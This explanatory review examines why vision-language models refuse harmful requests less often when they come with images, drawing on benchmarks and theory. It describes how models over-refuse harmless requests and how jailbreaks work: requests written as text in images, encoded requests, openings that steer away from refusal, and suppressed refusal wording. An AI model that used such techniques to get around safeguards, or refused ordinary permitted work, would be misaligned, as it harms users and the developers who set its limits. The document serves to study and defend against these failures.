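# Why refusal training in vision-language models may not match what pre-training taught them, and what this means for defences

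## How does a vision-language model learn to see, and how does it learn to refuse?

Vision-language models are AI systems that take images and text as input and answer in text. People use them to read receipts, interpret charts, check handwritten mathematics and operate computer screens. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer despite that training.

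A vision-language model learns to understand and to refuse in different stages of training. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, teaches it to make sense of its inputs, using huge quantities of text and of images paired with text. Safety training (also called safety alignment) comes later and teaches it to refuse, using far fewer examples. Several research groups think this mismatch explains a recurring failure in which a model that refuses a harmful request in plain text answers the same request when it arrives with an image or inside one.

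### Three networks and the training that joins them

A vision-language model usually joins three networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a grid of vectors, lists of numbers that summarise what each patch of the picture contains. A projector, which is a small network, converts these into vectors that the backbone, a language model, can process much as it processes words. The backbone then writes the answer. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA, the standard example of this design, and many safety experiments use models descended from it. LLaVA's first projector was a single matrix W. If Z is the encoder's output, the backbone receives H = W·Z, a sequence of vectors with the same dimension as its word vectors, placed before or after the user's question.

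Two example inputs illustrate the stages. The first, from LLaVA's training data, is a photograph of people surrounded by luggage next to a black SUV, with a question about what challenges they face. The second is a photograph of a weapon, with a request for instructions on building one. This second input is explicitly harmful if the text states the request outright, and implicitly harmful if the text only asks how to make the object in the picture, because the harm can't then be recognised without the image.

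The encoder is trained first. LLaVA uses the encoder from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet using 500,000 search queries, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query to keep the subjects roughly balanced.

CLIP's training was contrastive, meaning that the model learned by telling matching image-caption pairs from mismatched ones. For each batch of N images and their N captions, the image encoder and a separate text encoder turn each item into a vector, and the similarities between every image and every caption fill an N × N grid. Only the N entries on the diagonal are true pairs. The loss, which training minimises, scores each row as a multiple-choice question about which caption belongs to an image, and each column as the reverse question.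 It falls as the true pairs become more similar and the N² − N false pairs less so. Radford and colleagues set N at 32,768, so each question had 32,767 wrong answers.

After this stage, the luggage photograph's vector is close to those of captions about cars and suitcases, and the weapon photograph's vector is close to those of captions that name the weapon. CLIP also learned to read some of the text in images. Much of what a model needs to recognise a harmful picture is therefore present very early, but the encoder cannot refuse because it produces no text.

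Next, the projector has to make the encoder's vectors usable by the backbone. Liu and colleagues used 595,000 image-caption pairs for this, each with a short instruction to describe the image, and they froze both the encoder and the backbone so that only W could change. The loss, in the notation of Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, comes down to

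−log P(caption | image)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the true caption. The model predicts the caption one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the loss is a sum over tokens. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.9 adds only 0.11.

This loss contains no term for refusal. If the weapon photograph appears in the caption data, the target is a sentence naming the weapon, and any probability the model puts on an apology leaves less for the correct caption. Captioning a picture of a weapon is harmless enough. Text-only pre-training has no refusal term either, yet language models learn to refuse afterwards without much trouble.

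The backbone has often finished its refusal training before it receives any images. Its weights stay frozen during caption training, so this stage cannot erase the refusal training. But the projector learns only from captions. Vectors that lead the backbone to write "a rifle on a table" meet the training objective, whether or not they would also trigger the refusal that the typed word "rifle" would trigger in a dangerous request. Yang and colleagues trace part of the safety problem to this stage, through the modality gap, which is the distance between a model's internal vectors for images and those for text.

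Instruction tuning follows, and turns a caption writer into an assistant. LLaVA's version used 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that call for reasoning. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote them from captions and from coordinates of the objects in each picture, without ever receiving the pictures themselves. The loss keeps its form and gains a condition:

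−log P(answer | image, instruction)

Only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. At this stage, Liu and colleagues updated the backbone along with the projector and kept the encoder frozen, whereas Yang and colleagues describe a general recipe that trains the encoder too. The target answer to the luggage question, which is used at this stage, explains that the group has a lot of bags and must fit them all into one car. By training on many such answers, the model learns to reason about a picture rather than just describe it.

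This data contains few examples like the weapon request. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* that LLaVA-style training includes few harmful samples and no extra safety fine-tuning, so the finished model inherits most of its refusals from the text backbone. Their measurements support this for text. The three vision-language models they tested refused harmful text about as often as their backbones did alone, so training on images had not erased the refusals learned earlier. These results don't show whether the inherited refusals extend to images.

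LLaVA skipped the next stage, safety training on images. In its simplest form, refusal fine-tuning, developers show the model a harmful request with an image and supply a refusal as the target answer. The loss is the same as the instruction-tuning loss above, so the previous stage could also have taught refusal on images if its data had included such examples.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same input, one marked as better, and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In the reinforcement learning variant, a separate model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. For the weapon request, the better answer is a refusal. For the luggage question, it is the helpful reply, so preference data can also penalise needless refusals. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026), a paper on safety training for models that can switch explicit reasoning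 on and off, cites both a 2024 safety fine-tuning baseline by Zong and colleagues, whose dataset is VLGuard, and SPA-VL, a preference dataset from 2025.

The right response to a question can depend wholly on the picture, as when a user asks "How do I make this?" under a photograph of a cake and then under a photograph of a weapon. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) argues that preferences between answers do not, on their own, teach a model how the image should change its judgement of the same question, so it offers a dataset that varies the visual context. The worry seems well founded, because if the wording of the questions in a safety dataset already reveals which ones are harmful, a model can reach a low loss while ignoring the images.

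### Adding vision late, or training on images from the start

The sequence above, with some reinforcement learning at the end, remains a common way to build these models. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes it as the typical curriculum. The main alternative is native multimodal pre-training. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines this as training a single model from scratch on mixed sequences of images and text, with an ordinary next-token loss computed only on the text tokens.

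The older route survives because it requires fewer resources. Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026) built a 15-billion-parameter model at Microsoft by attaching an existing encoder to an existing backbone, as described in *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*. They acknowledge that feeding image patches and text into one network from the beginning can tie words to pictures more tightly, but it takes much more computation, memory and data. The ZAYA1 report adds that early image data can destabilise the language model's training.

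Several large developers now train their base models on images as well as text during pre-training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion backbone parameters, pre-trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and image data, with images included from the start. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) lists Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash among other recent models that introduce images while training the base model. The approach can also change within one model family. According to *ASTERISM* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B had early-fusion pre-training, in which images and text are combined early on, but the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B did not.

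The word "native" is used loosely, though. DeepSeek's model still has an encoder (trained from scratch) and a projector. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) calls the whole Gemma 4 family natively multimodal, yet all but one of its models rely on a vision encoder whose weights stay frozen during pre-training. The exception, a 12-billion-parameter model, has no encoder and instead uses one matrix of 35 million parameters to map patches of raw pixels straight into the language model. Dropping the encoder can lower performance on vision tasks. In one comparison in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), a model with an encoder trained from scratch averaged 44.4% on visual question answering and an encoder-free model averaged 39.0%, while their scores on text tasks differed by about a point or less.

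Refusal depends on whether images are introduced before or after safety training. A backbone that learned to refuse before it received any images learned from text alone, and its response to a harmful picture is a by-product of later training. If pre-training includes images from the start, safety training comes after the model can see, and refusals learned on text are more likely to carry over to images because both have shared the same weights throughout. They may still not transfer, because the joint pre-training objective has no term for refusal and the network still represents the two kinds of input differently. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, found it worthwhile to balance the load on the model's specialised sub-networks separately for image and text tokens, because the two have distinct internal distributions. The difference in training order also limits how far results on LLaVA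 and its relatives apply to the newest models, which may not have inherited their refusals from a text-only backbone.

### What developers disclose about safety training on images

Aneja and colleagues give enough detail to show where safety data enters. They trained in three stages:

| Stage | Parts updated | Samples | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Projector | 2.0 million | Image captions |
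| 2 | All | 62.8 million | Questions and tasks about single images |
| 3 | All | 3.2 million | Long documents, several images at once, safety data |

The dedicated safety data appears in the third stage and draws on VLGuard, Hateful Memes (a dataset for detecting hateful content) and two other public datasets. That stage contains under 5% of all the training samples, and far from all of those concern safety. Its learning rate was also nearly thirty times smaller than the second stage's, so each training step changed the model's weights less. In Microsoft's automated safety tests, the finished model had a defect rate of 1.4% on text inputs and 4.5% on images. The requests in the two tests may not have been equally difficult, so the gap is only weak evidence that the model is less safe with images.

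Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training on a far larger scale but gives less detail about refusal. The Qwen team first trained only the projector, on 67 billion tokens, then the entire model on about two trillion more, and finally on 100 billion for very long inputs. The data for reading text in images alone included about 60 million samples. Later stages included fine-tuning on 1.2 million examples and reinforcement learning with rewards for following instructions, helpfulness, factual accuracy and suitable style. For safety, the team filtered out question-answer pairs with the potential to generate harmful content, which keeps harmful answers out of the data but doesn't add refusals. The report describes no refusal training on images, although the team may well have done some without reporting it.

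Google DeepMind falls between the two. The Gemma report lists the content its policies aim to prevent, including dangerous instructions, hate speech and harassment, and refers to "train-time mitigations" that align the model with those policies. It does not break these mitigations down into text and image examples. Outsiders can therefore work out fairly well how much these models learned about reading images, but seldom which forms of input their safety training covered. Claims about a mismatch in commercial models thus rest partly on inference, and the cleanest tests use open models whose training data researchers control.

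### Measuring refusal

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test inputs that get a harmful answer. Yang and colleagues report a similar measure, the unsafe rate, which is the number of harmful answers divided by the number of prompts. Reading thousands of answers by hand would take too long, so a judge model labels them. Yang and colleagues use Beaver-dam-7B, a classifier trained on human feedback about harmful content. Judges make mistakes and differ in strictness, so a rate of 30% in one paper and 40% in another may differ only because the papers used different judges.

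Refusal rate is the share of inputs that the model declines. On harmful inputs, the refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%. For example, a model that mistakes a weapon in a photograph for a garden tool, and explains how to make the tool, has neither refused nor done harm. The defence succeeds on this case if we measure harmful answers but fails if we measure refusals, which matters when the question is whether the model understood the image.

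Xu and colleagues measure defence success rate by asking a model to describe the harmful content of an image or text and having another language model, LLaMA-2-7B, judge whether the response is toxic. Their images include alcohol and cigarettes as well as blood and guns. Many people would want an assistant to describe a photograph of a beer bottle, so a low score on such images is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Comparing scores for text and images with the same content is more informative than looking at the absolute scores.

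A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *ContraSafe-VL* treats over-refusal as the opposite of the more familiar failure, in which a model overlooks something in a picture that makes a request dangerous. In over-refusal, the model reads danger into a picture that merely looks sensitive. Dedicated tests for over-refusal include DUAL-Bench, which *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) cites.

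Three sets of harmful inputs recur in the research. Yang and colleagues describe HADES as 750 harmful prompts across five scenarios, each paired with a related image from a web search. MM-SafetyBench (2024) pairs questions on various prohibited subjects with related images. FigStep (2025) presents the harmful request as text in an image. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a multilingual successor, cites MM-SafetyBench and FigStep. The three sets differ in how much of the harm a model could detect from the typed words alone, so a defence that works on HADES, where the prompt itself is harmful, may do little on FigStep.

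## How much refusal is lost when a request comes with an image?

Researchers measure the loss by giving a model the same harmful requests as text alone and with an image, then comparing how often it refuses. For example, if a model refuses 80 of 100 requests as text but only 50 with an image, its refusal rate has fallen by 30 percentage points. Because the requests are the same, the difference can't come from the image test having harder requests. Microsoft's separate tests of text and image inputs don't control for this.

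Researchers can make the image version of a request in two ways. They can add a picture and leave the typed words alone, which keeps the input explicitly harmful and changes only one thing. Or they can move the dangerous part into the picture, which makes the input implicitly harmful. People who want to get round a refusal may well try the second method, but it isolates the image's effect less cleanly because the wording changes too.

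### The same requests with and without images

*MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models and two closed ones on 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, each in a text version and an image version. GPT-4o mini labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The paper also proposes a way to restore the refusals lost when a request comes with an image.

| Model | Refused, text alone | Refused, with image | Fall in points | Share of refusals lost |
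| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.56% | 0.62% | 40.94 | 99% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35% | 4.01% | 26.34 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.00% | 49.79% | 32.21 | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.23% | 49.28% | 26.95 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02% | 57.00% | 26.02 | 31% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03% | 46.91% | 22.12 | 32% |

Every model in the table refused less often when the request came with an image. Refusal rates fell by an average of 31.61 points for the four open models and about 24 points for the two closed models.

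LLaVA-NeXT's refusal rate fell by about as many points as Llama-3.2's, but LLaVA-NeXT refused fewer than a third of the typed requests to begin with, so it lost a much larger share of its refusals. The last column shows each fall as a share of the model's text-only rate. The two LLaVA models, from 2023 and early 2024, lost nearly all of their refusals, while the other four lost between 31% and 39%. The newer models clearly do better, but losing a third of refusals because the request arrived in a different form is still a serious weakness.

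### Does the image version ask for the same thing?

These drops in refusal would mean much less if the image versions were vaguer than the typed ones, because a model can't be expected to refuse a request it can't understand. Zhang and colleagues call this possibility semantic dilution and ran two checks to rule it out.

In one check, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash judged whether the two versions of each request had the same intent. They found a match in 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs. This is weak evidence that the pictures conveyed the requests, because the judges saw only the typed part of the image version and were told that it was meant to be the counterpart of the text-only request. In one example from the paper, the typed part refers to an activity that only the image names, so a judge without the image cannot know what the activity is and has to partly assume that the two versions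 match.

The other check is more convincing because it uses the models' own answers. Whenever an open model failed to refuse an image version, GPT-5.4-mini judged whether the answer addressed the original typed request fully, partly or not at all. Between 83% and 98% of the answers addressed it at least partly. A model could hardly produce such an answer without picking up the subject from somewhere in the input.

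Misreading the image can't explain LLaVA's result either. The judge found 16% of LLaVA's answers off-topic, and dropping that share from the count raises its refusal rate with images only from 0.62% to about 0.7%.

This check has weaknesses. Only 25% of LLaVA-NeXT's answers addressed the request in full, against 80% of Llama-3.2's, and a partial answer could be little more than a few remarks on the right subject. The sample also seems to have been small. Qwen2.5-VL's percentages work out as 60, 24 and 1 out of 86 answers, although the model had failed to refuse nearly 500 requests. And a model can identify the subject of a request without recognising that it is dangerous, so Zhang and colleagues' label for these answers, "intent-recognized", is a little too strong. The check does support the claim that the models identified the subject of the request in most of the answers.

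### Even a blank image has an effect

It is cleaner to keep the wording of the request unchanged when adding an image, and Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. If researchers rewrite the text and the model then answers, they cannot tell whether the image or the new wording was responsible. Fraud and privacy violations are also much harder to show in a picture than a bomb is, so some image versions may fail to convey the request.

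Adding a blank image to the harmful prompts in HADES reportedly raised the jailbreak success rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28.13% (presumably percentage points). The text of the prompts was unchanged and the image contained no request, so neither vague wording nor a failure to read the image can explain the rise. In this model, at least, adding an image is enough to weaken refusal.

The image's content also affects how much refusal is lost. Wei and colleagues added varying amounts of random noise to pictures related to the HADES prompts. As the noise decreased and more of the harmful content became visible, attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B succeeded more often. So both the presence of an image and its content seem to contribute to the loss.

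Subtracting the 28 points lost with a blank image from the 41 points that LLaVA lost in the matched comparison would not give the effect of the image's content, because the two figures come from different requests and different measures. The blank-image result also comes from a single old model, and the same test on a current one would be useful.

### The judge and the test set change the numbers

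The 31.61-point average looks more precise than it is. Zhang and colleagues later tested the same four open models, without any defence, on the image versions of 772 of the 972 requests. LLaVA's refusal rate rose from 0.62% to 25.39%, while Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 49.79% to 36.53%. The smaller set can't explain LLaVA's change, because LLaVA refused only six requests in the first run and about 196 in the second. Something else must have differed between the runs, perhaps the settings for generating answers or the way the judge labelled them.

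The change considerably affects the size of the fall. If we compare the later image results with the original text-only rates, the average fall in refusals shrinks from 31.61 percentage points to about 19, and LLaVA-NeXT's almost disappears (30.35% to 29.15%). This comparison is rough because the text-only rates cover all 972 requests. The average refusal rate still falls, but I would not rely on the exact figure for any one model.

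The results change even more with a second judge. Zhang and colleagues also scored the answers with Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety classifier that labels each answer as harmful or harmless. The table shows its results next to the refusal rates for undefended models given image inputs.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench: refused | MM-SafetyBench: harmless | VLGuard: refused | VLGuard: harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
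| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.39% | 61.40% | 8.42% | 94.80% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 29.15% | 72.28% | 21.15% | 98.57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.53% | 86.01% | 47.49% | 97.49% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 61.25% | 90.03% | 67.92% | 98.75% |

On the VLGuard test set, LLaVA fails about 92% of the time if we count every answer that isn't a refusal, and about 5% of the time if we count only answers that Llama Guard classifies as harmful. Harmless answers account for part of the gap. But the instructions for GPT-4o mini, which labelled the refusals, already counted warnings, vague generalities and bare descriptions of the image as refusals, so the remaining answers should mostly be ones that gave the user what they asked for. Either many VLGuard requests lead to nothing very dangerous, or Llama Guard misses a lot of harm.

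Refusal also depends on the form of the attack. Llama-3.2 refused 96% of image inputs whose text followed known jailbreak templates, but only 4.55% of those that presented the request as text in an image. Qwen2.5-VL refused 82% and 23% respectively. The text-in-image percentages are consistent with a set of 22 inputs, in which case each answer shifts the rate by about 4.5 points, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. An average refusal rate across several kinds of attack therefore depends heavily on how many of each kind the test contains.

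### Tests that a model can pass without looking at the image

A model can also get a good score on an image test while ignoring the images. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSBench*, call the cause visual leakage: the typed question already gives away what is dangerous in the picture. In their notation, a safety judge J looks at the text T and the image I, and an unsafe pair leaks if

J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe

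In other words, the judge would have called the text unsafe even without the image. The researchers applied this definition to four test sets, with Llama Guard 3 Vision as the judge. In JailbreakV, for instance, the judge found 65.36% of the pairs harmful, and 65.00% of all pairs were also harmful on the text alone. In each of the four sets, the image made the difference for fewer than 1% of the pairs.

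That figure probably understates the role of images somewhat, because a judge that misses harm in pictures will also miss pairs whose harm depends on the picture. The judge rated only 31% of the pairs in one set, Harmbench-mm, as harmful. Still, the typed text clearly reveals a large share of the harm in these tests.

Leakage can mislead anyone who uses such tests to choose a defence. Hu and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B several kinds of safety training and measured the share of safe answers:

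| Safety training | JailbreakV | SafeBench | VLSafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 51.07% | 50.61% | 25.32% |
| Fine-tuning on images and text | 81.93% | 99.20% | 95.95% |
| Preference training on images and text | 97.14% | 96.60% | 99.91% |
| Fine-tuning on text only | 95.75% | 96.40% | 99.64% |

Text-only fine-tuning comes within two points of the preference training that used images. But a model can get these scores by refusing dangerous words, and the tests don't measure what it would do if the words were harmless. The scores therefore don't establish that safety training needs no images, although a developer might reasonably conclude that from them and avoid the expense of collecting images.

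VLSBench removes clues that a request is harmful from the text of the question. The team generated harmful questions with matching pictures, rewrote each question until it was harmless by itself, and discarded pairs that no longer matched or were no longer dangerous, leaving 2,241 pairs. On these pairs, training on images and text works better than training on text alone. Every safe rate in the paper's summary chart is below 30%, including GPT-4o's.

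Leakage can be useful, as in the blank-image experiment. The text alone contains enough information for the model to refuse, so a drop in refusals must come from the image. A failure on VLSBench is harder to interpret because the model may never have detected the danger.

### Small gaps can also mislead

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of the same criticism in *CSR-Bench*. They say a model should base its response on the image and the text together. If either contains an obvious warning sign, the model can respond to that sign alone and still look safe. Their safety test therefore uses 1,087 image-question pairs in which each part seems low-risk and only the combination is dangerous. For a text-only control, they had Gemini merge the image's content and the question into one sentence.

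With images, 12 of the 13 models they compared scored lower on safety than with the merged sentence. The losses were modest, however. The average change was about −7 points, and individual models ranged from −13.8 to +4.7. Two models also appear in the MM-SafetyBench comparison, where they lost far more:

| Model | Fall on MM-SafetyBench | Fall on CSR-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 40.9 points | 8.9 points |
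| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.2 points | 9.3 points |

Much of the difference probably comes from how the model handles text alone. Qwen2.5-VL refused 82% of the typed requests from MM-SafetyBench, but it handled only about 56% of CSR-Bench's merged sentences safely, because the danger was subtle even in words. If a model often misses the danger in text, its safety rate has less room to fall when an image is added. A small gap can therefore mean either that refusals carry over well to images or that the model refused few of the text requests.

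CSR-Bench also tests harmless requests that look suspicious. All 13 models answered these normally less often with the image than with the merged sentence, by between 1 and 19.6 points. On this test, most models became worse with the image at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If images simply made models more compliant, over-refusal should have fallen.

A high safety score can hide a tendency to refuse harmless requests. Qwen3-VL-8B had the best safety score of the 16 models in the main test, at 70.3%, but it responded normally to only 63.1% of the harmless requests, the lowest share. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that some models refuse whenever a request contains a sensitive word. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since Gemini-3-Pro came second on safety, at 66.6%, and first on harmless requests, at 93.4%.

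### Where current models stand

The largest losses come from LLaVA models that are now two or three years old, and newer models show signs of improvement. On CSR-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 9.3 points of safety with images and its successor Qwen3-VL-8B lost only 0.2, although the version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons before answering lost 7.5. Some of the improvement may come from refusing more requests of every kind, since the share of harmless requests that got a normal answer dropped from 87.0% to 63.1% between the two generations. Among closed models, the falls of 26 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 22 for Gemini-3-Flash show that the problem persisted in much more recent systems, at least the smaller and cheaper ones.

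OpenAI's published safety scores for image inputs look far better. *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, reports the share of outputs that did not break OpenAI's policies when the text and image together formed a forbidden request. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.6% on hate, 95.0% on extremism, 92.3% on self-harm and 98.6% on erotic content. The scores don't rise steadily from one release to the next. The earlier GPT-5.3 Instant scored lower than Sol on self-harm (87.1%) but higher on extremism (98.9%).

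These scores don't contradict the falls in refusal. Any permitted answer counts as a success, whether or not it is a refusal. The tests include none of the weapon or cybercrime requests used in much of the research, and no text-only versions of their image requests. The card gives separate text scores, but OpenAI chose those prompts for their difficulty, so Sol's lower score on extremism in text (90.6%, against 95.0% with images) doesn't show that images make the model safer.

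OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the image tests, apart from a drop on hate that was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that Astra handles this kind of input at least as safely as its predecessor. The results don't show how many refusals Astra loses when an image is added to a typed request, which OpenAI could measure by running the same requests with and without an image.

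## In what sense can pre-training and safety training be inconsistent?

Many researchers blame these lost refusals on a mismatch between pre-training and safety training, but they use the idea to make at least four different claims. The first is that a model's goal of following instructions can conflict with its goal of refusing some of them. The second is that refusals may not extend to every kind of input the model understands. The third is that safety data cover only part of what pre-training covered, and the fourth is that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. These claims need different evidence and suggest different repairs.

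### Goals that conflict

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed the first two claims to explain jailbreaks of text-only models. It calls the first "competing objectives". Chat models learn to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can word a request so that the first two objectives conflict with refusing.

The conflict is built into the usual training objective. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers, but it also penalises the model for drifting too far from the model it started as, because too much drift would damage its abilities. If training finds the best trade-off for a given input, a standard result gives

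P(harmful answer) / P(refusal) = [P₀(harmful answer) / P₀(refusal)] × e^(−Δ/β)

where P₀ is a probability under the starting model, Δ is the extra reward for refusing, and β is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose that Δ/β is 7 and that the model can only refuse or give a harmful answer. If the starting model would have answered 90% of the time, training cuts this to about 0.8%. But suppose an attacker words the request so that a refusal would be a very unnatural continuation, and the starting model would refuse only once in 10,000 tries. The trained model then gives the harmful answer about 90% of the time. The reward for refusing is the same in both cases, so this failure can occur even on inputs that safety training covered well.

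Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested the idea on 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. One attack steered GPT-4 towards an opening that a refusal would be unlikely to follow. It got harmful answers to seven requests (22%), compared with two (6%) for a control with a neutral opening. Another attack discouraged the usual wording of refusals and got harmful answers to eight (25%), while a control that reversed its instructions got none. These counts are small, but the controls suggest that adding instructions does not by itself explain the results.

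Instruction tuning on images could create the same conflict in a vision-language model. Nearly all of LLaVA's image examples reward a helpful answer, so attaching any picture might make the model more likely to answer instead of refusing. That would explain the effect of a blank image on LLaVA. If this is the main cause, developers could rebalance the objectives, for instance by giving a larger reward for refusing harmful requests that come with pictures.

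### Refusals that do not reach far enough

The other failure that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt describe is mismatched generalisation. It occurs when an input is unlike anything in the safety data but pre-training has taught the model to understand it. The model can then follow the request instead of refusing.

Their main example is a request written in an encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. Large models had probably learned to read the encoding during pre-training, but safety training probably contained no harmful requests written in it. When both the request and the answer were encoded, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests and Claude v1.3 to 38%. When the requests were in plain text, the figures were 3% and 0%.

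GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gave harmful answers to only 3% of the encoded requests. 91% of its answers were unclear or off-topic, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. The stronger model was therefore more vulnerable to this attack, which is why Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argue that making models larger won't remove the problem. Each time a model gains an ability, its developer has to make refusal work on another kind of input.

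Another result from the same experiment weakens this example. When only the request was encoded and the answer could be in ordinary text, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 9% of the requests and refused 88%, while Claude gave none and refused 97%. If the safety data contained no encoded requests, refusal training still mostly carried over to them, though the models may have refused some requests only because they were encoded. The larger effect also required an encoded answer, in which the usual opening words of a refusal are less likely to appear. This fits the fourth claim at least as well as the second.

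Claude v1.3's response to role play is better evidence. Anthropic had apparently trained the model to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the study failed against it. It also refused a harmless request presented in the same way. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks succeeded. Refusal seems to have improved for the form Anthropic trained on, with some over-refusal, but not enough for other forms.

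These were closed models whose safety data outsiders couldn't inspect, and Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) soon applied both hypotheses to models that take images. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two ideas a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for failure were not sufficiently understood.

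*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes mismatched generalisation to overfitting, in which a model trained on relatively few safety examples can learn patterns specific to those examples. If so, developers should vary the examples, and adding more of the same kind would do little. The blank-image result doesn't show whether mismatched generalisation or competing objectives is the cause, because LLaVA's training both lacked refusals on images and rewarded helpful answers to them.

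### Does narrower coverage guarantee failure?

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models*, try to prove that the difference in coverage makes failure unavoidable. Their proof uses the support of a distribution, which is the set of inputs that have a non-zero probability under it. The first lemma states that

supp(D_align) ⊆ X_align ⊊ supp(D_pre)

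Here D_align is the distribution of safety training inputs, D_pre is the distribution of pre-training inputs, and X_align is the set of all inputs in the format that safety training uses, such as a chat format. The symbol ⊊ means "is a strict subset of", so safety training covers only part of what pre-training covered.

One of their reasons is that safety datasets are much smaller, often under 0.1% of the size of the pre-training data by their estimate. But a dataset's size doesn't determine the support of the distribution it came from, which is the same whether we draw a thousand photographs or a billion. Their point about format is better, since pre-training includes many kinds of text that never appear in a chat.

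The lemma follows from a definition. Lian and colleagues define the support of pre-training as X_align plus another set, X_unalign, that shares no inputs with it. X_align is therefore a strict subset of that support whenever X_unalign is not empty. The definition also assumes that pre-training covered every input in the safety format, which may be false if developers create new formats or new kinds of image for safety training.

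Still, the conclusion is plausible for vision-language models. Qwen3-VL learned to read text in images from so much data that its safety data probably does not include harmful requests in every style of image it can read.

But a strict subset doesn't imply failure, because models can work on inputs that weren't in their training data. To infer a failure from the lemma, we need to know how safety training affects the model's behaviour on inputs it didn't cover.

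Lian and colleagues address this in a second lemma, where they claim that the gradient of the safety loss, which determines how training changes the model's weights, effectively vanishes for inputs outside X_align. Their proof treats each input as if it had its own gradient, and sets that gradient to zero outside X_align. Inputs outside X_align do add nothing to the safety loss, but the model uses the same weights for all inputs, so a change made because of a typed request about a weapon can also affect its answer to a photograph of one.

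Their first theorem then gives the probability of an answer y to an input x outside X_align:

P_align(y | x) = P_pre(y | x) × e^(−γD(x, y))

P_pre is the pre-trained model's probability, D is a penalty for departing from that model, and γ is the penalty's weight. Inside X_align, the formula has another factor that favours safe answers. Outside X_align, it is just P_pre times the exponential factor, which is never above 1 because neither γ nor D can be negative. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so the exponential factor must equal 1 for every answer that the pre-trained model might give. The safety-trained model would therefore behave exactly like the pre-trained one outside X_align.

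So the theorem assumes that safety training has no effect outside its own data, as does the paper's lower bound on the risk from such inputs. This is a very strong assumption, and the encoded requests that GPT-4 and Claude mostly refused are some evidence against it.

Lian and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100% on 19 of 23 text-only models and an average of about 98%. These results show that a persistent attacker can usually find some input that works, which is a serious practical problem. They don't show that refusal disappears outside the safety data, because the method can try many variants of each request and stops when a judge labels an answer harmful. If each variant had only a 10% chance of success, independently of the others, at least one of 50 would succeed 99.5% of the time.

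A weaker premise, that refusal is less robust than understanding, would be enough to predict the losses seen with images. As inputs became less like the safety data, the model would start failing to refuse before it started failing to understand. Whether this happens depends on what the model learned to refuse.

Suppose that the safety data contain only typed requests for help building weapons. A model could learn to refuse when certain words appear, or when its internal state represents a request for dangerous help. Pre-training may already have made that representation quite general. Both models would refuse every harmful request in the safety data. Given a photograph of a weapon and the question "How do I make this?", the first would answer, but the second would refuse if the photograph led to the same internal state, even though it had never been trained to refuse a request containing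 an image. The models would differ in this way despite having the same safety data. Experiments that apply refusal signals found in text to image inputs provide evidence about which of the two real models resemble more.

### Training that mainly changes the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) calls alignment shallow if it mainly changes the model's probabilities for the first few tokens of its output, just enough to produce a basic refusal.

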